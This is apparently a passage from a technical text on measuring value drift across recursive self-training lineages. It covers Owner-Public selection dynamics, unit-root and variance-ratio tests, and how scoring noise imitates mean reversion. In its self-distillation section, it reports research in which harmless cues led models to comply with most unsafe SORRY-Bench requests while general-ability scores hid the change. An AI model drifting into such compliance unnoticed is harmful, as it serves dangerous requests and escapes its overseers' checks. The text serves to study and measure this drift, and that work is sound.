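Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, worked out where repeated selection leads if two parties with fixed preferences take part. An "Owner", such as a developer, selects from the model's outputs and trains the next model on the selection. A "Public" then selects from the new model's outputs, and its choices enter the data for later rounds. Each party chooses from a pool of K outputs, and the chance of choosing an output x is proportional to e^r(x), where r is that party's reward. Selection therefore multiplies the probability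 of x by the average, over random pools, of

K e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all K outputs in the pool)

This factor plays the same role as ω in the Price equation. The long-run result depends on the outputs that each party rates highest:

- If the Owner and the Public have the same favourites, only those outputs survive.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives.
- If they have no favourites in common, the Owner's favourites survive, and among these the ones that the Public rates highest.

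The probability of all other outputs shrinks exponentially, which an observer could mistake for a pull towards a resting point. Unlike the resting point of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the outcome depends on the starting model, because the surviving outputs keep their initial relative probabilities. If M₀ gives 80% of its top-rated answers in a cautious tone and 20% in a blunt one, and both parties rate the two tones equally, the lineage ends with the same 80:20 split.

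Falahati and colleagues also prove that, when the parties' favourites differ, no process of this kind can simultaneously preserve the outputs that only one party likes best, give both parties equal influence and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting model. The theory assumes that every model reproduces the selected data exactly, so it leaves out sampling noise and the pull from restarts, either of which could lead a real lineage to a different result.

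### Pushes from the generation settings

Directed movement doesn't require a judge. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, trained eight open models on a shared pool of the models' own text. In each generation, every model wrote continuations of short passages. Liu and Han then reset all eight to their base weights and fine-tuned them on the same 2,100 texts. They varied the share of the pool that came from one model, Phi-2, to see whether a dominant supplier would draw the others towards its style.

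All eight models moved in nearly the same direction. When each supplied an equal share of the pool they trained on, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words in five generations. The researchers also used a separate language model to represent each model's writing as a point in a space of text features. The average cosine between one model's movement and the movement of the other seven was 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. A random walk would not move eight models together, although sharing a pool also exposes them to the same sampling noise.

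The settings used to generate the text determined the direction of movement. Two penalties made words less likely once they had appeared in a text, and function words repeat most often. When Liu and Han removed both penalties, the base models wrote 302 function words per thousand words, and the rate rose in each of the next four generations.

Liu and Han compared runs by measuring *delay* and *departure* separately. They formed a route by joining the points that a model reached in successive generations of the equal-share run. For the same model in another run, they found the nearest point on that route. The delay is how far back along the route that point lies, and the departure is how far the model is from it. They then subtracted the delay and departure of a second equal-share run with different random numbers, to correct for chance differences.

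The table compares other pools with the equal-share pool after five generations. The last column gives delay as a percentage of delay and departure combined. Two numbers in a cell come from two runs.

| Main suppliers of text | Generations behind | Delay, % |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 50% | 0.75 and 1.3 | 54 and 57 |
| Phi-2, 90% | 2.7 and 2.5 | 72 and 64 |
| SmolLM2, 50% | 0.1 and 0.5 | 6 and 11 |
| Human text, 25%; Phi-2, 37.5% | 1.5 | 96 |
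| Human text, 50%; Phi-2, 25% | 2.4 | 98 |

Phi-2 mostly slowed the other models down. Whatever share of the pool it wrote, it never brought them closer to its own writing than the equal-share pool did. When Phi-2 wrote most of the pool, its own style changed slowly, so it kept supplying text from an early stage of the change. When a third supplier, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote half the pool, it and the other models moved at about the normal pace.

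The equal-share run continued for ten generations. The average distance from the starting point, measured as 1 minus the cosine between the two points, reached 0.083 after five generations and rose by only 0.015 over the next five. This measure grows with the square of the displacement, so the models were about 9% farther from the start at generation ten than at generation five. A constant push with restarts would produce this levelling off, and a persistence of about 0.6 would fit the two distances.

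The effect of human text is harder to interpret. In the equations for restarts and fresh data, a share of human text slows the movement and lowers the level where it stops. The runs with human text lasted only five generations, so the models might later have reached the same style as the others or settled nearer to their starting point. The study measured writing style and not values, so it does not show whether a generation setting could push a refusal rate as strongly.

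### Self-distillation with harmless cues

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports a much larger movement in safety. In the paper's form of self-distillation, a "student" copy of the model learns to match a "teacher" copy whose prompt contains an extra cue. In the recursive version, the student becomes the teacher for the next step after each small update.

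The researchers trained Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B on 20 harmful requests, all of which the initial models refused or answered safely. They used a short phrase as a cue, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". They then measured compliance with the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, none of which appeared in training. When the teacher wrote the training answers with the cue "Excellent", compliance rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3. When the student wrote the answers with the same cue, compliance reached only 47% to 57%. A control cue that told the model not to help did not increase compliance.

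Two further controls show that the recursion mattered. In one, the researchers kept the initial model as the teacher throughout. In the other, they fine-tuned the initial model on the 20 safe answers that the initial teacher had written. Compliance did not rise in either case, so the content of the original answers was not enough to cause the change.

As with a reference model, the cue's effect can accumulate only if the teacher moves along with the student. But accumulation alone cannot explain why the models became less safe. Adding either cue to the initial models' prompts left compliance about the same or lowered it, so repeating that effect should have kept the models safe or made them safer. The cue's effect must have changed as the weights changed.

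Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that recursion amplifies the shift. In Qwen3, the differences between the trained and initial models were concentrated in those words, which often determine whether an answer is a refusal. This supports their explanation but does not prove it. It also means that a value score can give no indication of which way a loop will move the model's values.

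Compliance in Qwen3 also rose without fixed cues, from 31% to as much as 64%, when a simulated user wrote the feedback with instructions to accept refusals and make only positive comments. The models that had trained with fixed cues kept their scores in mathematics and instruction following, so tests of general ability would not have revealed the change. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen3 models. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest, with 32 billion.

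The reported figures overstate how far compliance would typically rise. The researchers excluded checkpoints where more than 5% of answers were incoherent, then chose the one with the highest combined score on two sets of validation questions. The 94% and 97% were therefore measured near the models' most compliant point, after four and six passes through the 20 requests. Choosing checkpoints this way cannot explain most of the rise, because the control cue produced no increase with a checkpoint chosen by the same method. With further training, the models' answers became incoherent, and some echoed the feedback, so the high compliance was temporary.

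## Estimating trend, restoring strength and noise from a trajectory

A developer who has run a lineage for a while has a short list of value scores from which to estimate its dynamics. Fitting a straight line that predicts each score from the previous one gives estimates of the restoring strength θ, the resting point m and the noise size σ. The average change per generation gives the trend μ. With only about ten generations, the fit usually shows a pull toward m even when there is none.

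### Regressing each change on the current level

In an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the change from one generation to the next is

X(t+1) − X(t) = (1 − φ)m + (φ − 1)X(t) + σε

Apart from the noise, this is a straight line in X(t). We can therefore plot each change against the score that came before it and fit

change = a + bX

by least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The slope b estimates φ − 1, and the intercept a estimates (1 − φ)m.

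An invented lineage, for example, has refusal rates of 70, 72, 75, 71, 70, 67, 69, 65, 66, 69 and 67 per cent. These eleven scores give n = 10 changes.

| Quantity | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Slope b | from the fit | −0.43 |
| Intercept a | from the fit | 29.6 |
| Persistence φ | 1 + b | 0.57 |
| Restoring strength θ | −ln(1 + b) | 0.56 |
| Half-life | ln 2 / θ | 1.2 generations |
| Resting point m | −a/b | 68.7% |
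| Noise size σ | √(sum of squared errors / (n − 2)) | 2.7 points |

The conversion to θ works only for slopes between −1 and 0. At −1 or below, the estimated persistence is zero or negative, and the process has no half-life.

To estimate a trend, we assume there is no pull and average the changes. The intermediate scores cancel, leaving the last score minus the first, divided by n. The estimate here is −0.3 points per generation, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of about 0.9. The data are compatible with both no trend and a loss of 2 points per generation.

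The fitted pull is less informative than it looks. Its resting point has a nominal standard error of 2 points and the implied long-run spread is 3.3 points, so the developer might expect the score to stay between about 62% and 75% however long the loop runs. But if the same scores came from a random walk with steps of 2.7 points, the spread after 100 generations would be 27 points.

A plausible estimate of the resting point isn't evidence of a pull either. The formula −a/b equals the average score minus the average change divided by b. Whenever a record shows little net movement, the estimate is close to the average score, even if the scores came from a random walk, which has no resting point.

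### The likelihood version

The *likelihood* of a set of parameter values is the probability density that they give to the observed scores. Under the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, each score is normally distributed around a mean set by the previous one, so the log-likelihood, given the first score, is

−(n/2) ln(2πσ²) − Σ [X(t+1) − m − φ(X(t) − m)]² / (2σ²)

Maximum likelihood and least squares give the same estimates of φ and m, because these parameters enter the likelihood only through the squared errors. *Bias in the Estimation of the Mean Reversion Parameter* (Yu, 2012) uses this equivalence to study both methods at once. The estimates of σ differ slightly, because maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared errors by n instead of n − 2.

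Generations with no score are easier to handle with the likelihood. If k generations pass between two measurements, the persistence over that gap is φᵏ and the noise variance is σ²(1 − φ²ᵏ)/(1 − φ²). A program can use these values for each gap and search for the θ, m and σ that maximize the likelihood.

The likelihood also compares processes. In the example, the sum of squared errors is 73.0 for a plain random walk, 72.1 with a trend and 57.5 with a pull. The pull needs two more parameters than the plain random walk, and each reduces the sum by 7.7 on average. Useless parameters would do about as well, since in an ordinary regression each one removes about one unit of noise variance, here about 7.2. Dickey and Fuller (1981), in *Likelihood Ratio Statistics for Autoregressive Time Series with a Unit Root*, developed a test for this comparison, which asks whether a process with no trend and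 a persistence of exactly 1 could explain the data. (A "unit root" is a persistence of 1.)

### Why a random walk seems to revert

The regression compares each score with the average of the whole record, including later scores. A large upward step raises every score after it and therefore raises the average, which lowers the score just before the step relative to that average. Upward steps thus tend to follow below-average scores, and downward steps tend to follow above-average ones. This makes the fitted slope negative on average, even though each step is independent of the level.

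The effect is easiest to see with three scores. The fitted line then passes through two points, and the estimated persistence is the second change divided by the first. In a random walk, this ratio is as likely to be negative as positive, so the median estimate is 0, while the true persistence is 1.

For longer records, the standard approximation to the bias of the estimated φ is

−(1 + 3φ)/n

For a random walk, this is −0.50 with eight generations, −0.44 with nine and −0.40 with ten. The next table gives the average estimate of φ that the formula predicts.

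| True φ | 8 generations | 10 generations | 30 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random walk) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

An estimated persistence of 0.60 implies a half-life of 1.4 generations. The slope of −0.43 in the example, which corresponds to a persistence of 0.57, is about what a random walk would produce. Solving the bias formula for the true persistence φ raises the estimate from 0.57 to 0.96 and the half-life from 1.2 generations to about 15.

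That correction is rough. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, consider a linear formula too inaccurate for short series. They simulated 10,000 series for each of 191 values of φ and fitted a curve that corrects the estimate. With 15 observations, the curve turns any estimate above 0.5 into a value close to 1. The curve removed nearly all the average bias but made individual estimates more variable, and the typical error rose slightly, from 0.263 to 0.286. The method assumes that the process reverts, so a corrected value near 1 doesn't establish a random walk.

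Changing the estimator doesn't solve the problem. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, compared least squares, maximum likelihood, two simpler statistics and a Bayesian method with two priors. With ten observations, all performed poorly.

Yu shows that the upward bias in estimates of θ depends mainly on the length of time the record covers and hardly at all on the number of measurements within it. In a simulation with 756 daily observations over three years, the average estimate was nearly 1.5 per year when the true θ was 1. Shao and colleagues scored a model every ten training steps, which gave more information about the noise than two measurements would have. Scoring it every step would have added little information about a slow pull.

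Knowing the resting point in advance reduces the bias in φ to about −2φ/n, roughly half as large when the pull is slow. For φ = 0.9 and ten generations, Yu's more accurate formula still gives an average estimate of θ of about 0.22, when the true value is 0.105. In a loop that restarts from M₀, a developer might fix the resting point at M₀'s score, but any selection in the loop would make that value wrong.

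In the simulations in *On Finite Time Span Estimators of Parameters for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes* (2025), a longer time span reduced both the bias and the mean squared error of the estimates of m and θ for every combination of parameters.

### The Dickey–Fuller test

The usual way to judge a slope is to divide it by its standard error, which gives a t-statistic. In the example, the standard error is 0.30 and the t-statistic is −1.42. With ten changes, a value below −1.86 is significant at the 5% level in the ordinary t-table, because a true slope of zero should produce such a value only 5% of the time.

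That table is wrong for a random walk, whose t-statistics are centred well below zero for the same reason that its slopes are. David Dickey and Wayne Fuller worked out the appropriate distribution in 1979. MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, summarises extensive simulations in a formula for the 5% threshold:

−2.862 − 2.890/n − 4.234/n² − 40.04/n³

The threshold is −2.89 for 100 changes, −3.02 for 20 and −3.23 for ten. MacKinnon's simulations began at 20, so the figure for ten is an extrapolation. The 10% threshold for ten changes is −2.75, so an experimenter who used −1.86 would wrongly report a pull in well over a tenth of random walks.

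With the correct threshold, the test misses most real pulls. Suppose φ is 0, so each score is an independent draw around a fixed level. With ten changes, a typical t-statistic is about −3.1, and the test would miss even this extreme reversion roughly half the time. If φ were 0.9, the test would reject the random walk hardly more often than if the scores really followed one.

The test assumes that the noise in one generation is unrelated to the noise in the next. Experimenters can relax this assumption by adding earlier changes to the regression, but each addition leaves less data for the estimates, and a ten-generation record has too little already. The thresholds above also apply only to a random walk with no trend. To allow for a trend, the experimenter adds the generation number as a second predictor, which moves the threshold for a record of ten changes to −3.99.

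### The variance-ratio test

A random walk's variance grows in proportion to time, so a change over q generations should have q times the variance of a change over one. The *variance ratio* compares the two:

VR(q) = variance of q-generation changes / (q × variance of one-generation changes)

The variance ratio equals 1 for a random walk, with or without a constant trend. A pull toward a fixed value lowers the ratio, because part of each movement later reverses. Lo and MacKinlay developed the variance ratio test in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks* (1988) and applied it to 1,216 weeks of United States share prices.

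Lo and MacKinlay rejected the random walk because stock prices tended to keep moving in the same direction, not because they reverted. Successive weekly changes in one broad index had a correlation of 0.30, and the variance ratio VR(2) is approximately 1 plus that correlation, or 1.30. A lineage could likewise fail the test because selection keeps pushing it one way for several generations before weakening, so whether the ratio is above or below 1 matters as much as whether the difference is statistically significant.

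The variance ratio test assumes that successive changes in a random walk are uncorrelated, but one version allows the size of the noise to vary. This version suits a refusal rate, whose steps become smaller near 0 and 1. Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *The Size and Power of the Variance Ratio Test in Finite Samples*, found the test more reliable than the Dickey–Fuller test when the noise varies, and equally good at detecting a pull if the experimenter chooses the sampling interval well.

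The main weakness of the variance ratio test is that it relies on large-sample approximations. In the example lineage, VR(2) is 0.82 after the small-sample correction, with a standard error of about 0.32, so it doesn't differ detectably from 1. A pull with φ = 0.9 would give an expected VR(2) of 0.95, and a lineage would need about 1,600 generations for that 0.05 shortfall to be twice the standard error. Comparing ten-generation changes lowers the expected ratio to 0.65 but still requires about 375 generations.

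### The KPSS test

The Dickey–Fuller and variance-ratio tests both take a random walk as the null hypothesis and reject it only if the data strongly contradict it. With ten weakly informative scores, they usually fail to reject it, which is little evidence that the random walk is true. The KPSS test, introduced by Kwiatkowski, Phillips and colleagues (1992) in *Testing the null hypothesis of stationarity*, instead takes as its null hypothesis that the process is stationary, meaning that its distribution does not change over time, and tests for evidence of a random walk.

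*kpsstest* (Kagalwala, 2022) describes the model as a fixed level plus stationary noise plus a random walk. The null hypothesis is that the random walk's steps have zero variance. To test this, we subtract the record's average from every score and keep a running total of the differences. The total stays small if the scores keep crossing their average, but becomes large if they wander and spend long periods on one side of it. The test statistic is the sum of the squared running totals, divided by the square of the number of scores and by an estimate of the noise variance.

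That variance estimate must allow for correlation between neighbouring scores, since a mean-reverting process also spends time on one side of its average. The experimenter must choose how many generations of correlation to include, and in short records this choice can determine the outcome. For the example lineage, the statistic is 0.66 if we include none, 0.43 if we include one generation and 0.34 if we include two. The large-sample threshold at the 5% level is 0.461, so the same eleven scores count as evidence against stationarity in the first case and as consistent with it in the other two.

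Kagalwala's software chooses this setting automatically and supplies thresholds for as few as ten observations. But correct thresholds don't guarantee that the test can tell the processes apart. Kagalwala's reported checks of its error rates start at 50 observations, and even with 50, the recommended version wrongly rejected a process with a stable level 8.8% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

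Kwiatkowski and colleagues intended their test, KPSS, to be used alongside tests like Dickey–Fuller's. If only the Dickey–Fuller test rejects its assumption, the evidence favours reversion, and if only KPSS does, it favours a random walk. If neither rejects, the record contains too little information to decide. Amano and van Norden (1992), in *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof*, found in simulations that using both tests could make wrong conclusions less frequent. With ten generations and a moderate pull, most likely neither test will reject.

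### Pooling several lineages

If one lineage is too short, researchers can run the same loop several times and analyse the results together. Economists call such data a *panel*. The usual panel regression assumes that all lineages share the same slope b but gives each one its own intercept, and therefore its own resting point.

Pooling in this way reduces the scatter in the estimate but leaves much of the bias, because each lineage's scores are still compared with that lineage's own average. This is the *Nickell bias*, named after Stephen Nickell, who derived it in 1981. *Back to Feedback* (2025) explains that it persists however many units (here, lineages) a panel contains and falls by about half when the number of periods doubles.

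For random walks, the slope estimated from a very large panel converges to −3/(n + 1), where n is the number of changes per lineage. With ten changes, that is −0.27. A thousand random walks would therefore give a precise estimate of a pull with a half-life of 2.2 generations, even though random walks have no pull. The usual t-test becomes more misleading as lineages are added, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same. *xtlp* (2026), which studies a related type of panel regression, warns that researchers who ignore the bias reject true hypotheses far more often than they intend.

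That paper recommends a correction called the *split-panel jackknife*. It estimates the slope from the full record and from each half, then doubles the full-record estimate and subtracts the average of the two half-record estimates. For random walks with ten changes, the full record gives −0.27 and each five-change half gives −0.50, so the corrected slope is −0.05. For lineages with φ = 0.9 that have already settled around their resting points, the correction changes the slope from −0.34 to −0.12, close to the true value of −0.10.

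Another approach tests the estimate against the biased value directly. Harris and Tzavalis (1999), in *Inference for unit roots in dynamic panels*, derived such a test for many units observed over a short, fixed number of periods. Its statistic approaches a normal distribution as the number of units grows. Karavias and Tzavalis report that such tests perform better in short panels than tests designed for long ones.

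Lineages that start from the same M₀ and run through the same loop should share a resting point, unlike the countries or firms in most economic panels, so the experimenter can fit one intercept for all of them. Each score is then compared with an average across lineages, on which any single lineage's later steps have little effect. The estimated slope for random walks approaches zero as the number of lineages grows.

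A shared intercept causes the opposite error if the resting points differ: the regression overestimates persistence. Suppose half the lineages revert quickly to 60% and half to 80%. The lineages at 80% stay far above the common average generation after generation, which looks like high persistence in a regression with one intercept. The experimenter should therefore use a shared intercept only for true replicates. The lineages must also be independent, so they can't share training text or the random numbers used to generate it.

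### A worked case: eight turns of conversation

Dongre and colleagues fitted this regression to how far models diverged from GPT-4.1 over turns of a conversation, rather than over weight updates. Their record is about as long as those from many self-training experiments, and they published enough detail to check the method.

In the task behind these fits, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage under fixed rules about format, tone and length. Each new turn added an instruction that conflicted with the rules, such as a request for a personal anecdote. In some runs, the researchers restated the rules at the third and sixth turns.

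Eight turns give seven changes, and the paper's rank correlations are all multiples of 1/28, as expected for seven data points without ties. We therefore assume seven points and calculate the t-statistics below from the reported share of variance that each line explains.

| Model and condition | Slope b | Persistence 1 + b | Resting point | Variance explained | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no reminders | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 49% | −2.2 |
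| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 63% | −2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no reminders | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 | 49% | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reminders | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 | 28% | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no reminders | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 | 72% | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reminders | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 | 54% | −2.4 |

With seven changes, the 5% threshold from the ordinary t-table is about −2.0, and five of the six slopes have t-statistics below it. Only one is below the Dickey–Fuller threshold, which is about −3.5 when extrapolated to seven changes.

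The six slopes together are stronger evidence against a random walk than the individual tests are. For a random walk with seven changes, the bias formula predicts an average slope of about −0.57, and all six estimates are much steeper. Short-sample bias alone is unlikely to explain this, even though the runs shared a task and so were not independent. The divergences also stayed within a bounded range. In a second set of experiments, with simulated customers in shops and airlines, average divergence remained in a fairly narrow band from early to late turns. Reminders reduced it by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of the answers by 0.5 to 0.7 on a five-point scale. These results support Dongre and colleagues' conclusion that divergence did not build up in these conversations.

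A slope near −1 is not enough to establish the *restoring force* they describe. It means a persistence near 0, so one turn's divergence is almost no help in predicting the next. Unrelated random numbers around a fixed average would give the same result, because an unusually high number is normally followed by a lower one. For such numbers, the expected slope is −1 and the line explains half the variance of the changes. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B without reminders come very close to both figures.

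GPT-4.1 is the closest to a control because the reference model was also GPT-4.1. It should have little real divergence to correct, yet its slope is −0.96, about the same as Llama-3.1-70B's. The slope alone can't show that a model detects and corrects departures from its goal, because measurement noise and differences between the turns' instructions would also scatter the divergences around an average.

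Taken literally, the steepest slope contradicts the paper's conclusion. A persistence of −1.44 means that every displacement changes sign and grows by 44% each turn. A divergence 2 units above the resting point of 17.6 would be about 18 units above it after six turns and 26 units below it after seven, which is impossible because this measure of divergence cannot be negative. Dongre and colleagues' theoretical bound requires a persistence between 0 and 1, and five of their six estimates fall outside that range. The runs with reminders also violate the regression's assumption that the same rule governs every step. A reminder at the third or sixth turn is a scheduled push, and when the regression is fitted to seven changes, one or two pushes can determine the slope.

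Some of the paper's claims do not fully match its results. The paper says the rank correlations between level and change are stronger than −0.7, but two of the six are −0.32 and −0.54. It also says that reminders lowered the resting points, but the estimate for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

Eight turns are also too few to rule out slow movement. For Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, the scatter around the fitted line has a standard deviation of 4.3. A trend of 0.5 per turn would add 3.5 over the whole conversation, which is less than that standard deviation. The regression would still give a slope near −1 and a stable resting point, even though the same trend would add 50 over 100 turns.

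## Measurement error, short chains and hidden movement

The regressions and tests above treat every value score as exact, but each score is estimated from a limited number of sampled answers. Researchers sample new answers in each generation, so the error in one score doesn't carry over to the next. A lower score therefore tends to follow an unusually high one, even if the model's values have not moved back. Short records already make mean reversion look stronger than it is, and scoring noise adds to this bias.

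### How noise imitates a pull

Suppose that a model shows some tendency in 21% of its answers, and that an experimenter samples 60 answers to measure it. The standard error is √(0.21 × 0.79 / 60), or 0.053. Call this scoring noise s, and suppose that the true value follows a random walk with steps of σ = 0.03. The observed change in one generation is

true step + new error − old error

The new error raises or lowers this change, then has the opposite effect on the next one, when it becomes the old error. The variance of the observed changes is σ² + 2s², and the covariance of two successive changes is −s². Their correlation is therefore

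−s² / (σ² + 2s²) = −0.0028 / 0.0064 = −0.43

Without scoring noise, successive changes in a random walk would have zero correlation. In an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process that has settled around its resting point, the correlation is −(1 − φ)/2, so −0.43 would imply a persistence of 0.14 and a half-life of about a third of a generation. An experimenter could therefore mistake a random walk for a loop that corrects most of each displacement within one generation.

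Running more lineages doesn't solve the problem. In a large panel of ten-change random walks, short-record bias alone produces a slope of −0.27, and scoring noise of this size changes it to −0.79. Using a shared intercept removes the short-record bias, but the noise still produces a slope of about −0.4.

Sampling more answers helps. About 3,300 answers per checkpoint would shrink the correlation to −0.05, the value a real pull with φ = 0.9 would produce. Comparing distant generations also helps, because true steps accumulate across generations while scoring errors don't. In this example, real movement accounts for 14% of the variance in one-generation changes and 62% in ten-generation changes.

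The standard error of 0.053 is too high if some prompts bring out the tendency much more than others and the experimenter reuses the same prompts. Suppose the model shows the tendency 70% of the time on 30% of the prompts and never on the rest. The overall rate is still 21%, but the standard error falls to 0.032 and the correlation becomes −0.35.

### Scoring the same checkpoint again

An experimenter can measure scoring noise directly by scoring each checkpoint twice, with fresh answers to the same prompts. The model is the same both times, so any difference is noise, and half the average squared difference estimates s². Subtracting 2s² from the variance of the observed changes leaves σ². In the example, 0.0064 − 0.0055 gives 0.0009, or true steps of 0.03. Because this is a small difference between two larger numbers, an accurate estimate requires many repeats.

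Two scorings also allow a fairer regression, in which the experimenter uses one scoring for the current level and the other for the change. An error in the level no longer appears with the opposite sign in the change, so noise can't create a negative slope, although it does flatten a real one.

A *state-space model* handles both kinds of variation together. It keeps the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck equation for the true value X and adds a second equation for the score:

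Y(t) = X(t) + error

The likelihood of the scores Y then gives estimates of φ, m, σ and s. In principle the data can separate a noisy random walk from a pull, because noise makes only neighbouring changes correlated, while a pull also makes changes further apart correlated. But with φ = 0.14, the correlation two changes apart is only −0.06, which is too small to detect in ten generations. Fixing s at the value from repeated scoring and estimating only φ, m and σ is much better.

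Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety scores vary. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets. They ran each combination with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. The score was the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled.

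Scoring the same checkpoint repeatedly gave results that differed enough to change a researcher's interpretation, and scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. A noise estimate from M₀ may therefore be too low for later generations. Changing the training seed added more variation. In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Sampling error alone would typically spread five such scores over less than 0.05, so part of the gap probably came from training, although the largest of many gaps is also more likely to be inflated by chance.

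In a lineage, variation from the training seed is part of σ, because the next generation learns from whichever model training happened to produce. Variation from sampling test answers is part of s and does not carry over to the next generation. Fraser and colleagues could attribute the differences between models to the seed alone at temperature 0, where a model always writes its most probable answer.

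They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, which amounts to one generation of unfiltered self-training. Its score ended only slightly above where it started, far below the scores after training on human-written answers. If steps in a self-training loop are usually this small, scoring noise will be large by comparison.

### Three measurements of the same people

Sociologists have the same problem when they ask people the same survey question several times. In 1969 David Heise published a way to separate measurement error from real change with three rounds, or *waves*, of measurement. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. If r₁₂ is the correlation between waves 1 and 2, and so on, the reliability of the middle wave is

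r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Noise in wave 2 lowers r₁₂ and r₂₃ but not r₁₃, and real change cancels out of the ratio r₁₂r₂₃/r₁₃. In the example, the scores of many lineages at generations 10, 20 and 30 would have correlations of r₁₂ = 0.58, r₂₃ = 0.72 and r₁₃ = 0.48, which gives a reliability of 0.87.

The same three waves can test for a pull, because independent errors add nothing to the covariance between two waves. In a random walk, generation 10 has the same covariance with generation 30 as with generation 20. With φ = 0.9, its covariance with generation 30 is 35% of its covariance with generation 20. Both calculations need many lineages, and both assume that each lineage's next true value depends only on its current one, which is false if every lineage has its own resting point.

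Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined that possibility in people. In their "active updating" model, each answer starts from the previous one and changes persist, as in a random walk. In their "settled dispositions" model, each person has a fixed level, and every answer is a temporary departure from it. They predicted the third answer from the first two:

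expected y₃ = a + b × [w × y₂ + (1 − w) × y₁]

If people return to a settled level, the two earlier answers are equally informative and the weight w is 0.5. If changes last, the more recent answer contains all the useful information and w approaches 1.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from the United States General Social Survey, which interviewed the same adults three times over four years. Most weights fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 questions showed no evidence of lasting change. One question asked whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves, and 147 of them kept the new answer in the third. If every change had been temporary, about 129 would still have given the new answer in the third wave, so the evidence for lasting change is an excess of only about 18 people.

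They warn that measurement error pushes w towards 0.5, sometimes by a lot. In the example, every true change in the noisy random walk is permanent, but measuring it at generations 10, 11 and 12 would give a w of 0.59. Measuring it at generations 10, 20 and 30 would give 0.84. Experimenters using this method on lineages should therefore leave long gaps between waves.

In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used separate terms for lasting change, each person's settled level and temporary variation. Of 536 three-wave datasets, 71% favoured settled dispositions, 16% favoured updating and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favoured updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. A gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it, so the method gave the right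 answer in a case where the process is known.

Later work disputes what these results imply. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* objects that comparing models this way tests whether people change, not how much. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, while studies of long-running panels have found changes after major life transitions. Evidence of stability from short lineages is limited in the same way.

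### The dispute in evolutionary biology

Biologists who use the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process to compare related species can also find a pull where there is none. Cooper, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models*, tested how often this happens. They simulated traits that followed a pure random walk along family trees of 25 to 1,000 species, then used a standard likelihood test to choose between a random walk and a pull. In some simulations they added error equivalent to 1%, 5% or 10% of the evolution since the common ancestor.

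The table gives the share of datasets, for one type of tree, in which the test indicated a pull. That share should be about 5% when there is no pull and no error.

| Species | No error | 1% error | 5% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.5% | 15.7% | 31.8% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 7.8% | 25.1% | 80.7% | 95.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

Larger datasets gave more false findings when the data contained measurement error, and fewer when they didn't. Rejecting a pure random walk was correct in the cases with error, because the data also contained noise, but attributing that noise to a pull was wrong. Adding species has much the same effect as adding lineages. Measured in the same way, the error in the example of 60 answers would be about 31% after ten generations, far beyond the worst case in the table. Cooper and colleagues recommend simulating the random walk for the dataset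 being tested and comparing the real result with those simulations.

Eight years later, Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues (2023) published a rebuttal, *A Cautionary Note on "A Cautionary Note"*. Thomas Hansen, who had introduced the method, was among the co-authors. They object that biologists mainly use these models to ask whether species in different environments have different optima, which the simulations did not test. This matters less for language-model lineages, where the usual question is whether there is a pull to a single resting point.

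They also argue that researchers should look at the half-life and its uncertainty as well as the test result. When they repeated the simulations without measurement error, the test wrongly indicated a pull in 8 of 50 datasets in the worst setting. In seven of those eight, the plausible range of half-lives extended beyond the age of the tree. A pull that slow is hardly different from a random walk. They call the contest between the two processes "largely fictitious" because the two are ends of a continuum.

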